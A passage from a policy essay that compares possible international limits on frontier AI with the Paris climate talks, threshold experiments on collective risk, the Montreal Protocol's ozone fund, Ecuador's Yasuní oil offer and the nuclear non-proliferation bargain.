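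Shue's distinction between necessities and luxuries is more useful, because a treaty could exempt crop diagnosis, basic medical advice and teaching software, as he wanted to exempt cooking fuel. But a single frontier model can serve both a rural clinic and a luxury travel agency, so regulators could not separate the two kinds of use when a company trains it.

### Gradual harm and sudden loss

Perlo defends the analogy by arguing that governments began to act on climate change before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and could do the same with AI. The convention supports his argument because it does not allow a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. He wants negotiators to draft binding limits now, because it took 21 years of annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement and AI is moving much faster. He concedes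 that the AI race involves sharper security rivalry and that a few countries control most of the computing power. The Harvard International Review agrees that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields favour a scientific body like the IPCC over a treaty, though it still expresses hope for a broad agreement.

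A scientific body on AI risk would have less data than the IPCC. Governments can estimate emissions from fuel use and compare them with rising temperatures. If a pledge proves too weak, they can strengthen the next one, and the damage in the meantime is usually limited. Nobody can measure how much catastrophe risk a new AI system adds, and one developer could cause a sudden loss for everyone before governments saw a problem to correct.

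Partial participation could still help. Suppose ten developers each create a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe every year. If nine eliminate their share, the total falls from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent, just as emissions fall when nine of ten equal polluters stop. But the tenth developer may then attract the others' customers and engineers and use them to take bigger risks. Carbon limits cause a similar problem when factories move abroad to escape them, but taking in a few factories doesn't enable a country to cause a catastrophe for all the others.

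Letting each country choose its own limit would work especially badly for AI risk. If nine countries each allowed a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and a tenth country allowed one in 100, the total would be about 1.1 percent, with over 90 percent of it coming from the tenth country. An agreement modelled on Paris would therefore need a common maximum for every country able to build frontier AI. There are few such countries, so the agreement would need far fewer signatures than Paris did, but both the United States and China would have to sign.

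## The choice between 1.5°C and 2°C, and experiments on shared thresholds

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target, but it also contains a common limit on global warming. Governments argued about the limit for years, a rare case of states with very different stakes bargaining over how much shared danger to accept.

### Who wanted which limit

Rich countries settled on 2°C first. The European Union adopted it as a goal in 1996, the G8 group of large economies endorsed it in July 2009, and the Copenhagen Accord attributed it to "the scientific view" that December. But scientists had no common view on the limit. They agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are, as Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) point out in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

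The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a group of 44 countries, demanded a warming limit of 1.5°C. Its slogan, "1.5 to Stay Alive", became a rallying cry for more than 100 nations and allied the islands with the African bloc (Common Dreams, 2015). Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, wrote that a goal of about 2°C would "condemn Africa to incineration".

China and India were wary of the 1.5°C limit because it left less room for their emissions to grow. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For 2°C the figure was about 1,350 billion tonnes. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the smaller budget would last less than 13 years and the larger one about 34. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia also had reason to object, because a tighter limit means more oil stays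 in the ground.

Countries with high development stakes do not always tolerate more risk. Many of the poorest countries wanted the strictest limit, 1.5°C. Governments in Sub-Saharan Africa supported it, even though people there were the most willing to take risks with money in the survey of gambling choices described earlier. This is probably because their countries are more exposed to harm from warming. A country that depends on rain-fed farming, or whose land may disappear under the sea, loses more from the same half degree, whatever its taste for risk.

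However, the limit would have required little sacrifice from these countries. Small island states produce less than 1 percent of the world's emissions, so other countries would have to make nearly all the cuts. India had many poor and exposed people too, but it would have had to give up some coal, and it was much less keen on the limit. A developing country with no frontier AI company is closer to the islands' position than to India's. It could ask for a strict limit on frontier training and lose only the cheap tools that such training might have led to.

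### How 1.5°C got into the treaty

Between 2013 and 2015, IPCC scientists and government negotiators met in a "structured expert dialogue" to review whether 2°C was an adequate goal. The dialogue's organisers, quoted in EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015), recommended treating the limit as a "defence line" rather than a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe. According to Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that advises island states, the dialogue also found significantly greater risks for small islands at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

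This strengthened the islands' case, because if 2°C had been safe, they would have been asking others to pay for an unnecessary margin. If harm increases with warming at every level, any limit is a choice about how much harm to accept and who will suffer it. Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaign newsletter, reports that in June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to pass the conclusions to the negotiators drafting the Paris treaty.

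Some experts thought the argument over numbers was a distraction. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins complained of "too much talk about goals" in Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?*, and wanted governments to focus on strengthening national pledges. The pledges were weak. Thoriq Ibrahim, the Maldivian minister who chaired AOSIS, said in BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks* that they put the world on course for about 3°C of warming.

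At the Paris talks, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led an informal group that became known as the High Ambition Coalition. The EU, the United States and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries joined it, and Brazil followed near the end. With rich and poor countries on the same side, China, India and Saudi Arabia could not easily present 1.5°C as a rich countries' demand. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, write that its inclusion in the Paris Agreement surprised many observers but followed a long struggle led by AOSIS.

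In Article 2, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The text does not record who gave up what in exchange, but the outcome shows what opponents of the lower figure got. "Pursuing efforts" is a weaker promise than "holding", and the agreement does not divide the effort among countries. The accompanying decision states that the article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The United States had insisted on this exclusion, which mattered a great deal to countries that expect to lose land.

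Oil exporters kept the word "decarbonisation" out of the Paris Agreement. A participant's account from Climate Analytics (2015) describes an "allergy" to nearly any term containing "carbon". The agreement instead calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which allows oil sales to continue if removals offset the emissions.

### What the number changed

Global temperatures in 2024 were more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Climate Analytics (2025) notes that the Paris limit refers to averages over 20 to 30 years, so one hot year does not breach it. But the long-term average is close to 1.5°C, and the COP Universities Alliance calls exceeding it "imminent". Governments now discuss "overshoot", which means passing the limit temporarily before temperatures fall again. In *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), a response to a UN report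 on overshoot, the island states of AOSIS insist that the limit still binds.

Countries fall short of their emissions goals in the same way. *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2025) cites the UN Environment Programme's calculation that keeping to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by 42 percent between 2019 and 2030. Fully implementing every national pledge would cut them by 10 percent. Under existing policies, the agency expected warming of 2.6 to 3.1°C by the end of the century.

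That is roughly what the pledges of 2015 implied. Governments have therefore turned many of their promises into policies without getting much closer to the goal. The lower figure still had some influence. At Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, and after it appeared in 2018, many of them set targets of net zero emissions by about 2050. Nobody can say how much more warming would be forecast without the goal, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over the same period.

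An AI treaty could set two limits, as the Paris Agreement does for warming. For example, governments could agree to hold the yearly risk of catastrophe below one in 1,000 and try to get it below one in 10,000. Cautious and confident governments could both sign that, though nobody could measure whether the risk was below either limit.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Researchers have used laboratory games to test whether groups will pay to avoid a common disaster. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2008. Six students each receive €40, and in each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The target is €120, so a fair share is €20, half of each player's money. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it doesn't, they all face a chance of losing that money, which the researchers set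 at 90, 50 or 10 percent.

| Chance of losing everything | Average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the players were right to keep their money. At 50 percent, a player who cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because everyone would have been five times better off if the group had succeeded. These players at least agreed on the odds, but if some governments think they are in the top row of the table and others think they are in the bottom, they will disagree about whether to pay at all.

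A moderate AI accident might not frighten governments into cooperating, although this is a common hope. Milinski and Innocenti tested something similar with 540 students in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Every second round, players in some groups lost money if their group had fallen behind schedule. The loss was £1 each time in one version and rose from £1 to £16 in another. Contributions increased before these deadlines and fell again afterwards. These groups reached the final target no more often than groups that faced no losses along the way.

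### Unequal wealth and unequal exposure

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues adapted the version with a 50 percent risk to include rich and poor players. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players began the rounds they controlled with €28 and the rich ones with €40. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of what they planned to pay.

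| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If everyone had paid the same amount from then on, the poor players would have ended with €14, the same as they could expect if nobody paid. The rich players would have ended with €26 instead of an expected €20. The poor therefore had no financial reason to accept equal payments. In successful groups, the rich paid more in the free rounds until both types had contributed about €20 over the whole game.

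Rich players in successful groups also contributed more from the start, paying an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Announcements seem to have helped. Six of ten groups succeeded with them and two of ten without, although with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more. In AI talks, a promise of benefit sharing might be more persuasive if poorer countries received some of the money or computing power before they had to commit.

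The island states were more exposed as well as poorer. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, varied wealth and exposure separately in a game with 510 German students. Groups of identical players reached the target 38 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent when wealth differed and 67 percent when exposure differed, with some players standing to lose 90 percent of their savings and others 60 percent. It was 59 percent when the poor players were also more exposed, although in theory selfish players in those groups would have paid nothing.

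These results suggest that countries can cooperate despite their differences, but the evidence is fragile. Even the largest gap, between 38 and 67 percent, would appear by chance about six times in 100 if exposure made no difference. Waichman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which success was considerably lower when the rich faced less risk than the poor. Rich countries could plausibly face less risk from AI too, if they have stronger hospitals and better-protected power grids.

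Exposed players did not generally pay more for their protection. When only exposure differed, most successful groups split the cost about equally, and when wealth differed, most split it in proportion to wealth. Splitting by wealth resembles the ability-to-pay argument in the climate talks. But in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another experiment with unequal wealth, the poor players contributed disproportionately.

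Why players face different risks can matter too. Malthouse and colleagues put players in groups of four, two of whom faced a 50 percent chance of loss and two a 90 percent chance. When a lottery assigned the risks, 76 percent of groups reached the target, but only 40 percent did when the risks depended on scores in an arithmetic task. Before the game, the players said what each type should fairly pay. If everyone had paid the average answer, a group would have collected just under £22, short of the £24 target. Part of the shortfall came from players who suggested that their own type should pay less than the other.

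Rich players can also pay poor ones to act. Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions*, found that such payments increased emissions cuts and overall welfare without binding enforcement. Players representing developing countries made most of the cuts, and players representing developed countries mostly paid for them. This is encouraging evidence for side payments, but a donor can pay for real emissions cuts a few at a time, checking each batch before paying for more, while abstaining from a dangerous AI system might be all or nothing.

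### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The players in these games knew their exact target, but nobody knows which AI capability would make a catastrophe likely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when players don't know the target. They put 400 people in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own purchases, but neither was binding.

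When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who held back one expensive chip would save €1 but could cost every player, including himself, €15. So each player had an interest in keeping the promise if the others did. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) describes this as nature herself enforcing the agreement.

In other groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1 percent of €15), and the chip earns another €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for €1, while the group gets €2. The ten players would do best by buying all 200 chips, but each would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

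| Average per group | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Chips pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Chips bought | 151 | 77 |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed and pledged more than groups with a known one, but then contributed about half as much. When the threshold was known and only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. If governments behave the same way, they can disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still cooperate, as long as they know what threshold would trigger it.

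Countries would have to know the threshold quite precisely. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges for the threshold. If it could be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only if w is below about 16. Consistent with this calculation, Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided catastrophe with a range of 20 chips, while 40 percent did with a range of 10. They add that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so warning of a danger is still worthwhile when nobody knows where the threshold is.

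Their own experiment had less gloomy results. It lasted ten rounds, so players could see what others had paid and respond. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe on average when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42 percent chance when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Most of that drop came from the uncertainty itself rather than from selfishness. The groups with an uncertain threshold paid about $101 on average, close to the best joint choice of about $107, which would have given them only a 44 percent chance.

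Halfway through, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the average chance of avoiding catastrophe to 61 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. Most groups given the narrower of these ranges aimed for about $120, its midpoint, which left them with an even chance of catastrophe. Another $2 from each player would have made them safe, but only a fifth of the groups paid enough.

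### From the games to an AI limit

AI researchers cannot determine to within 10 percent where a capability becomes dangerous, and they have no agreed scale for measuring it. The games therefore suggest that governments would announce a cautious goal, pledge less than it requires, and then do less than they pledged. Climate policy since Paris fits that pattern, though perhaps simply because cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular with voters.

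A capability threshold of the kind governments promised to define at Seoul in 2024 would give everyone a known line, but crossing it would not automatically bring a loss. In the chip game, a group that bought 149 chips instead of 150 lost €15 per member, whereas a company that trained a model slightly above an agreed line would probably suffer no harm. Warming of 1.51°C would probably not trigger a sudden loss either. Governments would therefore have to attach their own penalty to crossing the line. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay outside an agreement.

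The larger possible loss makes cooperation on AI easier than in the game. If a catastrophe had cost each player €100 instead of €15, one more chip would have been worth €1.05 to its buyer even with the full range of 100 to 200, so buying it would have been in each player's own interest. Human extinction would be far worse for every country than a pause in training. But a government that saw only a 1 in 100 chance that any such threshold existed would count the loss at a hundredth of its size, and could again have no incentive to cooperate.

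Having few players also helps. In a group of ten, nine-tenths of the benefit from each player's restraint goes to others, compared with half when there are two equal players. But the only gain from rushing towards the threshold in these games was the money players saved, whereas a country that builds a more capable AI than its rival might also gain wealth and military power.

Most of the players were students, and they risked about €40 or less. They trusted the researchers, who told them that a threshold existed and how likely each outcome was, but no minister could be so sure about AI. Unlike a student who gives up €20, a negotiator also has to think about a parliament, an industry and an election.

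In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let groups elect representatives to play for them and vote them out afterwards. Voters tended to choose representatives who paid less than their share and relied on others to make up the difference. The others usually did, so everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. Milinski and Innocenti found that this tactic fails when too many players use it, because the remaining players cannot cover the gap. If the United States and China both relied on others to show restraint over AI, no other country could make up the shortfall.

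## Two attempts to pay for restraint: the ozone fund and Ecuador's oil offer

In one of the climate games, rich players paid poor ones to cut emissions, and the group ended up better off. Governments have tried similar payments. Since 1991, rich countries have paid poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country now belongs to the agreement. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field untouched if other countries replaced half of the revenue it would lose. When it gave up six years later, it had received less than half a percent of the amount it had asked for.

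### Why India and China stayed out of the ozone treaty

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, break down the layer. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. According to *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, an article on the environmental news site edie, these countries needed the time to find money and introduce substitutes.

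India and China still refused to join. Few of their households owned a refrigerator, rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and a handful of foreign chemical companies controlled the substitutes. A developing country also had to stay below 0.3 kilograms per person during the ten years. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a complaint about this limit, made in London that June. A developing country's delegate said that national CFC quotas were driving away investors and that poorer countries had to keep their use 70 percent below that of rich ones.

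The two countries had a strong bargaining position because rich countries could have given up CFCs entirely and still not saved the ozone layer. The two had about two billion people between them, and if each person had used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

### The price of joining

Developing countries asked for money and technology, and in London governments promised both. They agreed to end CFC use by 2000 in rich countries and ten years later in poorer ones. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years. The budget could rise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties", by which negotiators had India and China in mind. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

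India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and both she and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it at home. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries joined in the first year after London. The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each person in India and China, whereas the poor country in the two-country AI example wanted at least $80 a person every year.

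The price was so low because the fund paid only the "agreed incremental cost", meaning the extra expense that a country bears because it complies. A factory could claim for new equipment, patent fees, retraining and, for a limited period, more expensive chemicals. It had to subtract any savings and choose the most cost-effective option. An invented refrigerator factory shows how this works:

| Item | Amount |
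|---|---|
| New foam and cooling equipment | $900,000 |
| Patent fees and retraining | $100,000 |
| More expensive chemicals, for two years | $300,000 |
| Savings from fewer leaks, for two years | −$100,000 |
| Grant | $1,200,000 |

The table leaves out the factory's profits because the factory goes on selling refrigerators. If the owner also wanted to double production, the fund would not pay for the expansion. If the factory had used 120 tonnes of CFCs a year, the grant would come to $10 per kilogram of annual use. Many recent projects are smaller. Refindustry's *UNIDO secures $14 million for 43 cooling and climate projects* (2026) reports a batch of projects, approved in July 2026 for the UN's industrial development agency, that averaged about $330,000 each.

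Recipients have as much say over the ozone fund's rules as donors do. Its executive committee has seven members from each side, and if they can't reach a consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group. Donors can therefore refuse inflated claims, and recipients can block terms they consider unfair.

Each donor paid a fixed share based on its UN dues, up to 25 percent. The United States paid the maximum, Japan about 13 percent and the Soviet Union about 12 percent. Developing countries that used too much CFC per person did not qualify for special treatment under the treaty, so a few, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also had to contribute. This rule avoided part of the trouble that Kyoto's fixed list of rich countries later caused.

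The treaty gave recipients some protection if donors defaulted. Governments wrote into it that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that could not comply because the help was inadequate could report this, and the others could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case. The fund could commit only money it had already received, so a factory owner did not have to rely on a foreign government's pledge.

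One major donor agreed to the fund only on the understanding that it would not set a precedent for other negotiations. The treaty now provides that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. A donor that pays a few million dollars to save the ozone layer may reasonably worry about being asked to pay much more for the climate.

### Trade bans and results

Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They banned imports of CFCs from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They planned to extend the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider extending it to products made with CFCs. These measures put pressure on non-members because the 60 members in 1990 accounted for over 90 percent of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. A country outside the treaty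 would have struggled to find supplies or sell its appliances abroad.

The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade bans. The 1987 protocol already included trade restrictions, and India and China stayed out until governments added the fund. But in 1990 the most serious bans had only just begun or were still to come, so the bans may have had more influence by the time the two countries joined.

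By the end of 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the fund had approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. Developing countries had phased out 510,094 tonnes of consumption and production, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. They had eliminated CFCs and several other chemicals, and expected to eliminate most of the rest by 2030. Dividing the approved money by the tonnage gives about $9 per kilogram. This is only a rough cost, since the fund also pays for work on gases that warm the climate without harming ozone, and some factories would have switched anyway.

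The fund's total spending over 35 years is less than 3 percent of the climate finance that rich countries reported for 2024. Rich countries also gained a lot from phasing out CFCs. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the skin cancers avoided were worth far more to the United States than giving up CFCs would cost. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had substitutes to sell and came to support the limits.

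### Cheating and payments that backfired

In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, though countries were declaring almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had gone back to the banned chemical because it was cheap. China had already received money from the fund to close its CFC plants. The authorities cracked down and emissions fell again, but only after years of cheating. In July 2026 the fund's committee agreed on pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

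Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to stop. The treaty based each developing country's later CFC limits on its average use between 1995 and 1997, so a country that used more in those years could use more afterwards. The cap of 0.3 kilograms per person kept this incentive small. The fund also refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, so nobody could build a CFC plant just to get a grant for closing it.

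A separate scheme under the Kyoto Protocol had weaker protection. It gave companies in developing countries carbon credits for cutting greenhouse gases, and rich countries could buy the credits to meet their own targets. One of the gases was HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying one tonne therefore earned about $187,000 at the 2009 average credit price of $16 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the price used in *Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016). A typical plant produced around 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, so the credits added about $5,600 per tonne of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant itself sold for.

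Burning the gas cost a tiny fraction of that. Some plants produced more of the by-product when they could claim credits for it and less when they couldn't. The refrigerant also damages the ozone layer, so money from the climate treaty was rewarding production that the ozone treaty was trying to end. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Under the ozone fund's rule, the plants would have received the cost of buying and running an incinerator, so they would have had much less reason to make extra waste.

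### Ecuador's offer

Ecuador asked for part of the revenue it would lose, a much larger sum than an incremental cost. President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly in 2007 that his country would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The park has an extraordinary variety of wildlife and is home to two Indigenous peoples who live without contact with outsiders. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's digest of official documents, *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), the government valued the oil at $7.2 billion in 2007 and asked the world for half, or $3.6 billion. Ecuador would bear the rest of the loss, which higher oil prices had raised to over $5 billion by 2013.

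The $3.6 billion came to about $4.26 a barrel. Ecuador also estimated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so donors would pay about $9 for each tonne avoided. That seems low compared with the $16 price of carbon credits in 2009, even before counting the value of the forest.

Anyone who gave at least $50,000 would receive a guarantee certificate for the same amount. The certificates paid no interest and had no expiry date, but Ecuador promised to refund them if it ever drilled. The United Nations Development Programme would manage the money, which would pay for renewable energy, conservation and social programmes.

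A refund would have protected donors only in part. If Ecuador had drilled after 20 years, a donor who had paid $100 would have received $100 back. At a 5 percent discount rate, that refund would have been worth about $38 at the time of the gift. Ecuador would in effect have had an interest-free loan. Bucaram and colleagues also found the legal and financial arrangements for refunds unclear, and the government might already have spent the money on dams or wind farms.

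By 2013, donors had pledged $336 million but delivered $13.3 million. Italy had promised $44 million of the $52 million committed to the UN-managed fund, but deposited less than $4 million. Spain and Luxembourg each paid a little over $1 million. Chile, Colombia, Georgia and Turkey gave $100,000 each. Indonesia promised $1 million and deposited nothing. The United States, China and Japan did not contribute, according to the American broadcaster PBS.

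Correa cancelled the offer in August 2013. According to the Indian newspaper The Hindu, he said that "the world has failed us" and that Ecuador had asked for shared responsibility rather than charity. The idea was still popular in Ecuador, with PBS reporting more than 80 percent support in polls.

### Why so few donors paid

Many critics blamed Correa. According to the campaign group Amazon Watch, they said donors became less confident because he seemed to be holding the park hostage. Bucaram and colleagues point out that oil exploration continued in and around the park during the offer, and that the constitution allowed Correa to stay in office only until 2017. A donor in 2010 could therefore count on him to keep a supposedly permanent promise for at most seven years.

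They also argue that buyers would have replaced Ecuador's oil with oil from elsewhere. If they replaced half of it, the real price of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide would be about $18, twice the apparent price. In their simulations, the discount for replacement and uncertainty reached 60 percent even over long periods, so a donor who wanted only the carbon savings should have valued a $100 certificate at about $40. But this calculation leaves out the park's wildlife and people, which other oil fields could not replace. The researchers answer that the park already had legal protection, so donors would have been paying Ecuador to obey its own laws.

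Donors had also recognized that setting a precedent could be expensive. Germany's parliament unanimously supported the offer, but the country's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund, partly because other countries might make the same demand. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had officially supported the idea, which probably added to his concern. At Ecuador's price per barrel, paying oil producers to leave a tenth of the world's proven reserves in the ground would have cost about $720 billion.

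Free-riding made all of this worse. A country that received 5 percent of the benefit from a cooler climate and a surviving forest would get back five cents' worth for each dollar it gave. The ozone fund had the same problem but assigned each donor a share. The United States would have owed Ecuador $900 million on the fund's scale, but Ecuador had no way to make any country accept such a bill.

Bucaram and colleagues conclude that the offer failed because it was poorly designed, though they cite other researchers who blame its execution. They propose letting donors buy or lease the right to extract the oil and then leave it in the ground. Ownership would give donors a stronger legal claim than a certificate does. However, a future president could still seize the rights, and many Ecuadorians would object to foreigners owning the oil under a national park.

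### A vote to stop drilling

Ten years after the cancellation, Ecuadorians chose to give up the oil without any payment. In a referendum on 20 August 2023, nearly 60 percent voted to end drilling in the part of the park that the offer had covered. The Constitutional Court had given the government until 31 August 2024 to close the wells. In August 2024, the government asked for at least another five years and five months, ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* reports. By then it had closed one of 247 wells, and the energy minister put the cost of dismantling the site at $600 million, according to Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

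The wells were still producing about 44,000 barrels a day in the first half of 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025). At $60 a barrel, that is nearly $1 billion a year before costs. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to close the block by March 2026. In November 2025, campaigners filed a further lawsuit asking the Constitutional Court to enforce the vote and dismiss the responsible ministers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum* (2025).

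Juan Bay, president of the Waorani people, said in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026) that only ten wells had closed. Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that the government's plan would extend the shutdown to 2034. *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* (Silva, 2026) reports that a blown fuse stopped 161 wells in the block in September 2026, far more than the government had closed in three years.

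The donors therefore had good reason to doubt Ecuador's promise. A government with $3.6 billion to lose might have behaved better, since the state received nothing for the revenue it gave up after the referendum. But even a binding vote and two courts did not restrain a government that needed the money, and an international agreement on AI would probably have less power over its members than these courts had over Ecuador.

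### What an AI fund would pay for

The table compares the two cases with a possible agreement to limit frontier AI.

| | Ozone fund | Yasuní offer | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what the country gives up | Other chemicals, at modest extra cost | None for the lost revenue | Less capable AI, which may or may not be good enough |
| Payers | Rich countries, in fixed shares | Volunteers | A few rich states or companies |
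| Monitoring | Trade records and air samples | Easy, since wells are visible | Tests and computing records, with gaps |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade bans | None for non-donors | Possibly loss of access to chips |
| Timing of payment | Project by project | In advance, for a permanent promise | Negotiable |

An AI fund could calculate some costs as the ozone fund did. Suppose a company in a developing country must test a new model for dangerous capabilities and protect it from theft. Auditors can check the bills for engineers, computing time and security, and subtract anything the company would have bought anyway. Such a fund could be fairly small, and would remove one reason for a poor country to resist safety rules.

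The gains a country gives up by accepting a limit on frontier AI are much harder to price. Sub-Saharan Africa produces roughly $2 trillion a year, so the IMF staff paper's estimates of 0.4 to 4 percent would be worth between $8 billion and $80 billion a year after a decade. The region's negotiators would cite the larger figure and donors the smaller one. Neither side could say how much of the gain depends on frontier systems, and they would have no market price to start from, as they would with oil.

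The answer depends largely on how good the substitutes are. If cheaper AI below the threshold works almost as well, a fund could compensate a country for the small difference. If only frontier systems can design new medicines or raise growth substantially, the country's position is closer to Ecuador's. The success of small, cheap tools supports the first possibility, but nobody can compare a substitute with a system that doesn't exist yet.

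Payment could also tempt countries to start dangerous projects so that others would pay them to stop. The ozone fund addressed this with a cut-off date, and an AI fund could refuse to pay countries to stop any frontier programme that began after the agreement. That would leave most poor countries with very little. Only about 8 percent of the ozone fund's approved money has gone to countries that used small amounts of the chemicals, because a country with few factories had little to convert. A country with no frontier AI company would have even less to claim, so sharing benefits with it would need a separate justification, such as the danger it bears or its help in enforcing the rules.

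Trade penalties would work better on some countries than others. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, so a country that depended on imports would have a strong reason to join an agreement. But the United States designs most of those chips and China is building its own supply, so the two countries with the most dangerous systems would have less to fear. DuPont profited from the end of CFCs, but the leading AI companies in these two countries might not profit from a limit on AI.

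Paying in stages would help, as it did with ozone. Governments could also copy the ten-year delay for countries far from the frontier, since those countries could not build the most dangerous systems soon. However, governments had time to stop the Chinese foam makers who cheated because the damage built up slowly, and they might not have that time with frontier AI.

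## The nuclear bargain of civilian technology for restraint

Governments have also offered technology in exchange for restraint. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. But a reactor programme can give a country some of the skills and materials for a bomb, so the reward can make the promise easier to break. Countries that shared advanced AI in exchange for limits on its development would face the same problem.

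### What the treaty promises

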